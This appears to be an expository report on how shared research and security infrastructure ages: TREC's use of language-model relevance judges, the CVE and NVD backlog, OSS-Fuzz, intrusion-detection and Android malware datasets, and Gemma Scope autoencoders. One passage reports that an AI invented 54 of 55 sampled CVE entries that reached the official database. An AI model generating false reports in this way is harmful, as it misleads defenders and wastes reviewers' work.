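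According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz object on principle to using language models to judge relevance. They argue that ranking documents and judging their relevance are the same problem, so a model's judgments "may themselves represent a strong ranking method, rather than a valid evaluation metric". A search system that outperformed the judge would then lose points wherever the two disagreed. Ian Soboroff, who chairs TREC's programme committee, argues that relevance depends on the searcher's whole state of mind, which changes during the search. As a compromise that reduces human effort without replacing it, *LLMs as Assessors* proposes accepting a model's judgment where it is confident and asking a person where it is not.

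Clarke and Dietz are also among the organisers of Auto-Judge, another new TREC track for 2026, which tests the question. Entrants use language models to judge the output of systems in other tracks before any human has judged it. The organisers then rank the automatic judges by how closely they match the official human judgments. Because those human judgments do not exist when the models make theirs, no model can have memorised them from its training data, which is a danger with older collections. TREC planned to return judgments to participants around the end of September 2026 and to hold the conference in November.

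Until such tests succeed, TREC regards automatic assessment methods as "research topics rather than accepted practice". Its call for 2027 allows tracks to use them because TREC considers them necessary for research on systems that generate text. Proposers must say how they will validate the methods, and agreement with past TREC rankings is not enough. NIST says it can't predict how much human judging it will be able to fund, so every proposal must include an assessment plan that does not rely on NIST's resources.

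## Vulnerability catalogues and continuous software testing

NIST, which runs TREC, also keeps a catalogue of software security flaws, but has far less control over the catalogue's workload. Researchers and software companies published 48,171 new flaws in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). They had published more than 67,000 in 2026 by 18 September, and SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) cites a forecast of about 96,000 for the full year.

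A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner never intended, such as read private files or take over the computer. Once the developers have a fix, every organisation that runs the program has to learn that it is at risk and install the new version. Vulnerability catalogues are meant to make this quicker.

### Identifiers and descriptions

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, begun in 1999, gives each publicly known flaw an identifier made up of a year and a number. CVE-2017-0144, for example, is the flaw in Microsoft Windows that the WannaCry ransomware exploited to spread in 2017. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the list for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). More than 530 organisations can assign identifiers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

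The identifier is a standard in the sense defined earlier. It lets a patch notice, a scanning program and a news article refer to the same flaw, in any software. It has needed little maintenance. The original format allowed only 9,999 flaws a year, so since 2014 the programme has allowed longer numbers, and the old identifiers have stayed valid.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST founded in 2005, copies each new CVE record within about an hour. A contractor's analysts then add information that helps organisations decide what to fix first, which NIST calls enrichment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes the four parts of enrichment.

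| What analysts add | Standard they use | Work for each flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score | Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 | Judge how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much harm it allows |
| Type of mistake | Common Weakness Enumeration, a list of kinds of error | Choose a category |
| Affected products | Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a naming scheme | List the affected versions, adding new names to the dictionary where necessary |
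| References | None | Find public advisories and patches |

A finished vulnerability record does not go out of date the way an influenza strain does, because a flaw in version 4.2 of a program will always be in that version. The record does matter less as people stop using the version. The catalogue as a whole goes out of date because new flaws keep appearing, and analysts have to do the same work for each one.

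Scoring severity and listing products take up about 80 percent of the analysts' time. Software companies could write the product lists themselves, but even large ones have struggled with NIST's format, and analysts then have to redo their entries. Changes to the dictionary of product names arrive by e-mail, and an analyst handles each one by hand. CISA, which started a similar enrichment programme in May 2024, stopped listing products that December, partly because it took so long.

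The scoring standard also leaves a lot to judgment. The inspectors had pairs of their specialists score 69 flaws independently, and the pairs agreed completely on only 8 of them. An AI model was about as inconsistent. The test was strict because a basic CVSS rating has eight components, and a difference in any one counted as disagreement. If the components were independent, two people who agreed on each one three times out of four would match completely only 10 percent of the time. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and double-check every score.

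Enrichment is not very expensive compared with the other infrastructure described so far. CISA contributed nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of the NVD's funding, so the total was about $7.6 million. The American branch of the Protein Data Bank spent almost the same in 2023. If the NVD had the same budget in 2025, each record it enriched that year cost about $180.

### The backlog

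Until 2024 the analysts generally kept up. In 2021 a larger company had bought their contractor, which made it ineligible to renew a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, but the contract lapsed in February 2024 without a successor, and enrichment almost stopped. CISA had also ended its contribution. NIST signed a new contract in May, but the new team was not fully trained until November.

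NIST announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The inspectors calculated that meeting this deadline required processing about 6,200 records a month, but the analysts had never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

The analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, according to NIST (2026). That was still about 6,000 fewer than the number of new flaws. At that pace, clearing the backlog alone would have taken nearly eight months.

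NIST says submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, but it may have reported a ratio as an increase. The list gained about 18,300 entries in 2020 and 48,171 in 2025, which is 2.63 times as many. On those counts the increase was 163 percent, or about 21 percent a year. Analysts could perhaps have kept up with that growth by working faster each year, but the forecast for 2026 implies that the number of submissions will double in one year.

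On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* lists three groups that now have priority: flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems and web browsers. Other new flaws still appear in the database, but with the label "Lowest Priority". NIST moved the backlog from before 1 March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely scoring flaws that their submitters had already scored. Users can ask for an exception by e-mail.

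The inspectors blamed the backlog on a lack of planning. NIST accepted all their recommendations, but its lawyers objected that the draft report had ignored both the AI-related surge in vulnerability reports and the agency's legal duties, including one to score flaws in open-source software. The surge helps explain why the analysts never caught up, but not how the backlog began, since they were coping until their contract lapsed.

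The effect of the change depends on how many of the neglected records anyone needs. Google's threat researchers found that attackers had used only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The true share is higher because some attacks go unobserved, but it is probably still small. Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said in October 2026 that organisations can safely ignore most vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*.

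In terms of the earlier model, the yearly benefit *b* is close to zero for most records and large for a few. Enriching only those few would take very little work if analysts knew which they were. At a rate of one in 431, attackers would use about 220 of the 96,000 flaws forecast for 2026. But attackers also use flaws in niche products, as Cian Heasley of the security company Acumen Cyber pointed out in IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), and NIST's new rules give those products low priority until someone reports an attack.

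Delay is harmful for the records that matter. Google's data included a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that one group of attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week. The inspectors checked 226 flaws that CISA had listed as already under attack and found that NIST had not enriched 34 percent of them within one working day, the deadline the inspectors thought reasonable.

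Publishing a vulnerability probably speeds up some attacks. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and disclosure notices into working attacks more quickly. This is reaction in the sense defined earlier, although it changes the attackers' behaviour and not the flaw. Attackers usually can't change a vulnerable program the way they can rewrite their own malware.

### Funding and the flood of reports

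The CVE list nearly stopped growing in April 2025. MITRE warned on 15 April that its federal contract would lapse the next day, which would have left the website up but with no new entries, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. The extension ran for eleven months, and the original contract was worth $57.8 million, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. If the list had ended in April 2025, it would have lacked roughly 100,000 flaws by September 2026.

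The scare prompted others to prepare substitutes. Some members of the programme's board set up a CVE Foundation to explore other ways of running the list. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched its own identifiers, and a company called VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that numbering could continue in an emergency. If several of these had come into use at once, the same flaw could have had several names, and the list is useful mainly because it gives each flaw a single name that everyone uses.

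The CVE Board's minutes for 21 January (2026) record an assurance that there would be no funding cliff in March. Two months later, CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that, according to sources, the programme now had a protected line in CISA's budget. The terms are secret, and MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a board member. An amendment to write the programme into law failed, according to DiMolfetta, and CISA officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt.

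In late 2026 the programme therefore had money, at least for a time, but was struggling with the volume of reports. New entries rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security. The August total is about three times as many records as NIST's analysts enriched in an average month of 2025.

AI tools that search code for flaws account for part of the increase, but nobody knows how much, because CVE records have no standard label for flaws that AI found. The flaws that Google attributed to AI were more serious than the rest. Half of them let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's computer, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google's researchers thought this was largely because people use AI tools on the most sensitive software.

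AI also produces false reports. According to *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026), the security company JFrog investigated 55 CVE entries from one online code repository and found that an AI had invented 54 of them. The invented entries had still reached the government's official database. Someone has to check such entries, which takes more work than writing them.

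CISA published a framework for improving vulnerability records on 22 September 2026. It proposes metrics such as the share of records that meet defined quality criteria but sets no targets or deadlines, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) were sceptical, partly because the framework did not address the problem of naming software. CISA also plans to use AI to sort incoming reports, on a platform it is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases.

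The standards themselves may need to change. In August 2026 NIST asked the public, among other things, whether the current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough now that AI finds and exploits flaws, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). The identifiers have held up best so far, since they are numbers that don't describe the flaw and so contain little that can go out of date.

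### Testing the current version

A catalogue describes flaws that people have already found. OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google started in December 2016, searches for new ones in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It uses a method called fuzzing: it runs a program on vast numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watches for crashes.

To join OSS-Fuzz, a project's developers write a build script and one or more short functions, called fuzz targets, that pass an input to the code they want to test. OSS-Fuzz regularly downloads the latest version of the code and builds it with extra checks that stop the program if, for example, it reads memory it should not. Many machines run the targets at once. The fuzzer alters inputs at random, keeps any that reach new parts of the program, and alters those further.

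When an input causes a crash, the system reduces it to a smaller input that still causes the crash, works out roughly which code change introduced the fault, and sends the developers a private report. After they change the code, it reruns the input and closes the report if the crash is gone. Reports become public after 90 days, or sooner if there is a fix. Testing of the next version starts from inputs that proved useful on the current one.

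By Google's count, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025, up from 10,000 and 36,000 in August 2023. It was therefore still finding several hundred bugs a month after more than six years in operation.

In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), Zhen Yu Ding and Claire Le Goues examined 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found in 316 projects. They concluded that OSS-Fuzz often found bugs quickly and that developers often fixed them quickly. People rarely requested CVE identifiers for the security flaws among them. A bug fixed within a few days may never reach a released version, in which case users need no warning. But other flaws did reach users, so the CVE list omits some that deserved an entry.

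The upkeep of OSS-Fuzz differs from that of the NVD. In the earlier model, re-targeting costs rise in proportion to how often the target changes. But a new version of a project in OSS-Fuzz usually needs only computer time, because the same fuzz targets still work. People have to step in when a change breaks the build or when developers add functions that no target reaches. Google pays for the machines and does not publish the cost, so outsiders can't compare it with the benefit.

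The existing targets also miss a lot of old code. In November 2024 Google reported that fuzz targets written by a language model had found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz already covered. One was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written targets could not have found it. Running them for longer would not have helped, because none of them called the code in the right way.

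Attackers can also interfere with the tests. In 2023 someone who had spent years winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library, persuaded OSS-Fuzz to build the library without a feature that his later backdoor relied on. The tests would probably have missed the backdoor anyway, because he put part of it only in the release files and not in the public code repository. Still, he was deliberately trying to hide a target from the infrastructure that measures it.

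### How fast code changes

OSS-Fuzz treats every revision as new, and developers of large projects make many revisions a day. But most revisions change only a few lines, so counting versions can overstate how much the software has changed.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter directly measured whether software spoils or improves with age. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security, over seven and a half years and fifteen versions. For each reported vulnerability, they searched the project's record of changes to find when the faulty code first appeared and when the developers fixed it. They also traced which lines of code had not changed since the first version in the study, released in 1998.

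These old lines made up 61 percent of the code at the end of the study. If the system stayed the same size throughout, the old code disappeared at about 6.6 percent a year, a half-life of ten and a half years. If the system grew, the old code disappeared more slowly than that, because new code also reduced its share.

Of the vulnerabilities reported during the study, 62 percent were already in the code at the start. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that people were reporting these old flaws less and less often, so the original code was becoming safer. The improvement was slow. The old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, counted from the start of the study, and many had been in the code for longer. Researchers had had less time to find flaws in the newer code, so the near match between the original code's share of the vulnerabilities (62 percent) and its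 share of the code (61 percent) does not show that old and new code were equally safe.

Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues covered more software in a later study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), which examined thousands of CVE entries in eleven open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the browsers Firefox and Chromium. Finding exactly when a flaw entered the code is laborious, so they estimated the date from the age of the lines that developers changed to fix it. The estimate can be far off for a single flaw, but the errors largely cancel out when averaged over many flaws.

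The average vulnerability had been in the code for about four years, though this varied from about two years in Chromium to seven in OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, as the earlier formula assumes. A mean of four years gives a rate of 0.25 a year and a half-life of 2.8 years. This rate happens to match Pakes and Schankerman's estimate for patents, but here it measures how quickly developers remove flaws. Ordinary code lasted longer than vulnerable code, so the software as a whole was changing more slowly.

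During most of the period, Chromium's developers released a new version about every six weeks. An average flaw therefore survived about seventeen releases. A security researcher who knew part of the browser's code well could expect much of that knowledge to still hold several updates later.

The average age of the flaws developers fixed also rose as the code grew older. Both studies could count only flaws that somebody had found, so the true lifetimes are probably longer. If AI tools are now finding flaws that had been in the code for years, as in OpenSSL, then part of the 2026 doubling in CVE entries comes from better searching, not faster change in the software. Nobody appears to have worked out how old the flaws reported in 2026 are.

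## Malware and intrusion-detection datasets

Attackers rewrite their malware to escape detectors, much as viruses evolve to escape vaccines, so a fixed collection of known attacks records a target that changes in response to the defenses against it. The objection that shared infrastructure doesn't pay off when the thing studied keeps changing should hold here if it holds anywhere.

Researchers use such collections to train and test intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network or a computer for signs of a break-in, and malware classifiers, which predict whether a file is harmful. Many programs of both kinds use machine learning, meaning they derive their rules from examples that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless.

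### A simulated air base

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the agency behind TREC's first collection. Real recordings of network traffic contain private messages and details of break-ins, so the laboratory generated all the traffic artificially. It used a handful of real machines to imitate an Air Force base with hundreds of workstations, and mixed about 300 attacks into ten weeks of ordinary traffic. Developers tuned their systems on seven weeks of data with the attacks marked, then ran them on test data.

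The 1998 recordings also supplied the data for KDD Cup 99, a contest held with a 1999 data-mining conference. The organisers turned the traffic into a table with a row for each connection and 41 columns, such as how long the connection lasted and how many logins failed. The training set had about 4.9 million rows, roughly four fifths of them attacks. The organisers tried to imitate a changing target by including 14 kinds of attack in the test set that were not in the training set. People could apply machine learning to the table without knowing how networks work, which probably explains much of its later popularity.

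McHugh wrote in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that nobody seems to have checked whether the artificial harmless traffic set off as many false alarms as real traffic would. This affected the laboratory's main result, which compared systems by how many attacks they caught at a given rate of false alarms. Real networks also carry many malformed but harmless packets, and McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included them. The artificial traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four days he checked, compared with 500 in one university building with about 100 workstations.

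The mix of attacks was unrealistic too. Probes, in which an attacker scans for weak points, were by far the most common hostile act on real networks, but the 1998 data had only 64 of them, compared with 114 attempts by ordinary users to seize full control of a machine. Most of the attacks in the test phase hit the same three machines. A developer who noticed this could have configured a system to ignore the rest of the base to cut its false alarms, though McHugh accused nobody of doing so. He still considered the project the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison and expected the data to influence the field long after its makers had moved on.

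The laboratory's staff had a better opinion of the data. In *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, Haines, Rossey and Lippmann called both the traffic and the attacks realistic. They also announced LARIAT, a testbed for running new evaluations, which would have supplemented the fixed dataset.

Later critics found mistakes in the data that a learning program could exploit. Every packet carries a counter that each router along its path lowers by one. In 2003 Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan reported that two values of this counter appeared only in the attacks in the 1999 data, so a detector could score well by checking the counter alone. In 2009 Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues found that 78 percent of the training rows in KDD Cup 99 and 75 percent of the test rows were duplicates, mostly from attacks that flood a machine with identical requests. A program that recognised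 the floods scored well even if it missed nearly everything else. Tavallaee's group released a version without the duplicates, called NSL-KDD.

The telltale counter, the duplicates, the thin traffic and the odd mix of attacks would have misled researchers as badly in 1999 as in 2009. Age added other faults. The simulated victims ran operating systems such as SunOS 4.1.4 and early versions of Linux, which few organisations still used ten years later, and the attacks exploited bugs that had long since been fixed. The test had also become too familiar to developers, who had seen the answers many times. The history of these datasets is therefore weaker evidence for the objection than it looks, because it can't show how quickly a well-made collection would have gone out of date.

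Researchers kept using these datasets anyway. Atilla Özgür and Hamit Erdem reviewed 149 journal articles from 2010 to 2015 that used KDD Cup 99, and estimated that including conference papers and other journals would have tripled the number. Companies rarely release labelled recordings of real attacks, so there was little else to use. Researchers also had to test new methods on the same data as everyone else to compare them with published ones.

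### Why machine learning struggled with intrusions

By 2010 researchers had published many systems that learned what normal traffic looks like and flagged anything unusual, but network operators hardly used them. Operators relied instead on detectors that search for the patterns of known attacks. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked what made intrusion detection different from product recommendation, spam filtering and the recognition of printed characters, where machine learning had succeeded.

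Machine-learning systems are better at recognising things similar to their examples than at spotting something new. A spam filter is trained on plenty of both spam and ordinary mail, but a system meant to find novel attacks has examples only of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious.

Errors are also more serious in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A shopper can ignore a bad recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate each false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Suppose a network handles a million connections a day, ten of them attacks. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones raises about 10,000 false alarms, so even if it catches all ten attacks, only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

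Sommer and Paxson added that operators who learn only that some traffic is unusual still don't know what to do about it. Normal traffic varies enormously even within one network, which makes it hard to distinguish unusual traffic from hostile traffic. They considered the lack of public data perhaps the greatest obstacle to evaluation. The DARPA and KDD data were by then a decade old and, in their view, no longer adequate for any current study.

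They did discuss attackers who adapt to evade a detector, but thought the risk small in many environments because most attackers look for any vulnerable machine and won't put much work into fooling one victim's detector. Most of their explanation would apply even if attacks never changed. They advised researchers to look for a narrow class of attack, understand why a detector works, and test it on real traffic.

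### Training on the past and testing on the future

Malware classifiers posed the opposite puzzle, since their published results looked almost perfect. Papers on detecting Android malware reported scores of up to 0.99 out of 1, which led Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) to ask in *TESSERACT* whether the problem was solved. They concluded that flawed tests had commonly inflated the scores.

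The score is F1, which combines precision and recall. These are the same two measures used in search-engine tests, with malware in place of relevant documents. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), much the same team, repeated the work in an extended version, *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2018. About 10 percent were malware, close to published estimates for Android apps in general. They counted an app as harmless if no antivirus program on the VirusTotal website flagged it, and as malware if at least four did. They left out the cases in between, about 9 percent of the archive they sampled from, which probably made the task easier than detecting malware in practice.

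Kan and colleagues tested two classifiers that use the same information about an app, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. Drebin uses a simple statistical method that gives each feature a weight, and DeepDrebin uses a neural network. They divided the apps into training and test sets in several ways, with about 10 percent malware in each set.

| How they divided the apps | Drebin (F1) | DeepDrebin (F1) |
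|---|---|---|
| At random, with all five years mixed | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Harmless apps and malware from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 to 2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Only the last row resembles real use, where a classifier has to judge apps newer than those it was trained on. Drebin's score there is 45 percent lower than with random mixing, and DeepDrebin's is 57 percent lower. Random mixing raises scores because malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the training set is likely to contain a relative of almost every malicious app in the test set, including those from families that nobody had seen in 2014. The third row is flawed because, if the malware is older than the harmless apps, a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance from the use of system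 functions that did not exist when the malware was written.

DeepDrebin's F1 may have fallen less than the table suggests. Elsewhere, Kan and colleagues list 4,711 false alarms and 13,180 missed malicious apps for it over the four test years. If about a tenth of the apps were malware, those counts imply an F1 nearer 0.45 than 0.36. The discrepancy may arise because a neural network's results can vary between training runs.

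The proportion of malware also affects scores. With 90 percent malware in both training and test sets and the years mixed, both classifiers scored 0.98. When Kan and colleagues kept that proportion but trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, Drebin scored 0.80, compared with 0.47 at a realistic proportion. A test set that is mostly malware has few harmless apps to flag by mistake, so precision rises even though the classifier is no better.

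TESSERACT, the software that both papers describe, enforces three rules to prevent these errors. Every training app must be older than every test app. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates. The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in the real world.

### Measuring the decay

A single score for four years hides when a classifier began to fail, so the software also scores each month separately and summarises the results as the area under time (AUT). For a score P measured in N successive periods,

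AUT(P, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [P(X_{k+1}) + P(X_k)] / 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1,

where P(X_k) is the score in period k. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring months and then averages those results. Suppose that a classifier scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in four successive months. The pairs average 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45, so the AUT is 1.75/3, or about 0.58. A classifier that never declined from a perfect score would get 1. One that scored the same four numbers in reverse order would also get 0.58, so the AUT shows how well a classifier did overall but not whether it was getting worse.

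For that reason Kan and colleagues also computed it over shorter windows. After training on 2014, the yearly figures were as follows.

| Test year | Drebin (AUT of F1) | DeepDrebin (AUT of F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

If usefulness were proportional to this score, Drebin's obsolescence rate δ would have been about 0.35 between the first and second years, 0.27 between the second and third, and zero after that. These rates are closer to Pakes and Schankerman's 0.25 for patents than to the 0.69 assumed earlier. But a score of 0.39 may be worth much less than half as much as 0.78 to someone whose phone is at risk, since attackers will exploit whatever the classifier misses. In the last three months of 2018 both classifiers fell to 0.14 or below, which is worse than the score of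 about 0.18 that a program would have got by calling every app malware.

We can't tell from the study how much of the decay came from attackers reacting to detection. Kan and colleagues attribute it to changes in both operating systems and attack methods, and a new version of Android changes harmless apps too. Classifiers for other types of files also decayed much less. One for Windows programs, trained on three months of 2017, had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Its score dropped after January 2018, but the dataset's creators had deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 part, so some of the drop came from a change in the test. A classifier for malicious PDF documents had an AUT of 0.97, though over only ten weeks.

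The longer record also overturned the 2019 study's finding that deep learning seemed to withstand change better than older methods. On the new data, DeepDrebin led the older classifier 0.64 to 0.61 over the first two years, but the two were practically equal over all four.

### What it costs to keep a classifier current

A classifier needs new examples to learn to detect new malware, and somebody has to label them. Kan and colleagues compared three ways of handling new malware over the 48 test months. In full retraining, people label every new app each month and the classifier is retrained on everything. In active learning, they label only the apps about which the classifier is least certain, and add those to the training set. With rejection, the classifier leaves doubtful apps unclassified for a person to check.

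| Strategy | Apps for people to label or check | Drebin (AUT) | DeepDrebin (AUT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Label the least certain 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Label the least certain 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Label the least certain 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Decline doubtful cases | 29,391 (Drebin), 35,127 (DeepDrebin) | 0.54 | 0.61 |

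Labelling 1 percent of the apps, about 42 a month, achieved nearly half the improvement of labelling them all. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1 percent takes half a day's work a month, and labelling everything would take 52 days' work a month. The model given earlier included only full upkeep or none, but this study suggests that a little well-chosen upkeep can give the most benefit for the effort.

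A real service would have more work than this sample implies. If it received 3 million apps a year, 1 percent of them would be about 80 a day, the most the average company could manage. The experiment also used antivirus labels that had had time to settle. These labels can take about a year to stabilise, so a company that retrained every month would have to learn from some that later turned out to be wrong.

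Setting aside doubtful apps gave a smaller gain for more work. The scores exclude the apps set aside, which made up about 15 percent of the total for Drebin and did not improve its training. The method did better when Kan and colleagues first adjusted the share of malware in the training set, which requires no extra labels. Drebin then set aside fewer apps, 10,891, and its score rose slightly to 0.56. Over the first two years, DeepDrebin with both methods scored 0.80, slightly above active learning with a 25 percent budget. Setting aside doubtful apps may therefore suit a classifier that its owner replaces every couple of years.

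TESSERACT is a tool with a standard built into it, and both work on any classifier whose examples have dates. McFadden, Kan and colleagues report in *Impact of “TESSERACT”* that the 2019 paper had 415 citations by September 2024. They counted 61 citing papers that put their data in time order, and only 10 that used the AUT. These are the developers' own counts, and some of the researchers would probably have ordered their data by time without TESSERACT.

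### An archive that keeps its dates

The apps came from AndroZoo, a public archive at the University of Luxembourg. Its founders wanted researchers not to have to rely on what Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *AndroZoo*, call "small and quickly aging fixed datasets". Their software has collected apps from Google Play and other markets since 2013. AndroZoo held 27.4 million app files by June 2026, and antivirus programs check each one. By the end of 2023, more than 2,000 researchers had requested access.

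The archive keeps old versions of apps when new ones arrive. At the end of 2023 it had 8.7 million different apps, with an average of 2.74 versions each, and the versions of about 9,300 apps spanned ten years or more. Old apps, like old routing tables, remain useful for comparison as long as researchers know each app's date. For example, researchers used the apps from 2014 to measure how fast the performance of a classifier trained on them declines.

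This depends on correct dates, and many are wrong. Kan and colleagues took each app's date from a field recorded inside its code. They checked it for 25,000 apps against the day VirusTotal first saw each one, and the two always matched for the five years they studied. But by November 2023, 8.7 million files had 1980 in that field and another 7.1 million had 1981, together about two thirds of the archive. AndroZoo's *Lists of APKs* warns that the field is "mostly unusable nowadays". The false dates still turn up in new work, and *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies* (2026) explains that they are placeholders.

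AndroZoo's staff have added two other dates. Since June 2020 they have collected the upload date that Google Play gives for each version. Alecci and colleagues consider this date reliable, but it covers only apps from Google Play. The staff also publish the day each file entered the archive, though an app may have been available for years before that.

The archive's growth has also been uneven. It normally gains 2 to 4 million files a year, but in 2017 it gained fewer than half a million because of what Alecci and colleagues call organisational issues. Anzhi, one of the largest Chinese markets, later closed, which may have reduced the number again. Neither gap can be filled completely, because apps that developers have withdrawn may no longer be available anywhere.

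Using the archive also takes a lot of computing time. Kan and colleagues estimated that extracting Drebin's features from every file would take their three servers close to three years, which is one reason they used a sample of about 1 percent. In that time, the archive would have gained several million more apps.

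## Interpretability tools built for particular AI models

A malware classifier trained on 2014 apps still runs on 2018 apps, although it makes more mistakes. Some tools for looking inside AI models usually can't run on a later model at all, because they are fitted to the internal numbers of one network. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known example. Google DeepMind has published two large sets of them for its open models, and within months of each release a newer model replaced the one the set was built for.

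### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, each list has 2,304 numbers.

Each number responds to many unrelated concepts, as Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains, though researchers once hoped that each would stand for just one. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model gives each concept its own direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers, which lets it represent far more concepts than it has numbers. This works because few concepts are relevant to any one piece of text.

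A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo the mixing. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it as two steps:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, and f(x) is a much longer list that gives the strength of each "feature", or candidate concept. The function σ sets weak features to zero. In Gemma Scope, each feature has its own threshold for this. The second step adds up the directions of the remaining features to produce x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations. Training adjusts the W and b values to minimise

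‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀,

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for the number of features in use. A larger λ forces the SAE to use fewer of them. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B might have 73,728 features and use about 160 for any one token.

Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts an SAE should learn, so they read the passages where a feature is strong and try to work out what it represents. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 seems to respond to idioms.

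Researchers measure how faithful the reconstruction is in two ways. One is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a reconstruction no better than always guessing the average. The other is to replace the model's real activations with the reconstruction and see how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token.

An SAE is a program, but it is also a fixed record in the sense defined earlier, because it stores the directions found at one point in one network. A network trained from scratch arranges its directions differently, and its lists of numbers often have a different length, such as 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3 8B. The descriptions that people write for the features go out of date with the SAE, because feature 5,000 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 5,000 in another.

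### The two Gemma Scope releases

Before Gemma Scope, most work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on larger models covered a single layer, and some of it used private models. For Gemma Scope, DeepMind trained SAEs at three points in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in three of the 46 layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity penalties.

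DeepMind estimated that the computing came to about 15 percent of what it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting one part of that model's training. Lieberum and colleagues equate it to more than 20 percent of the computing used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, because recomputing them for every new SAE would typically have cost at least ten times as much as storing them.

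The second release was larger.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 31 July 2024 | 19 December 2025 |
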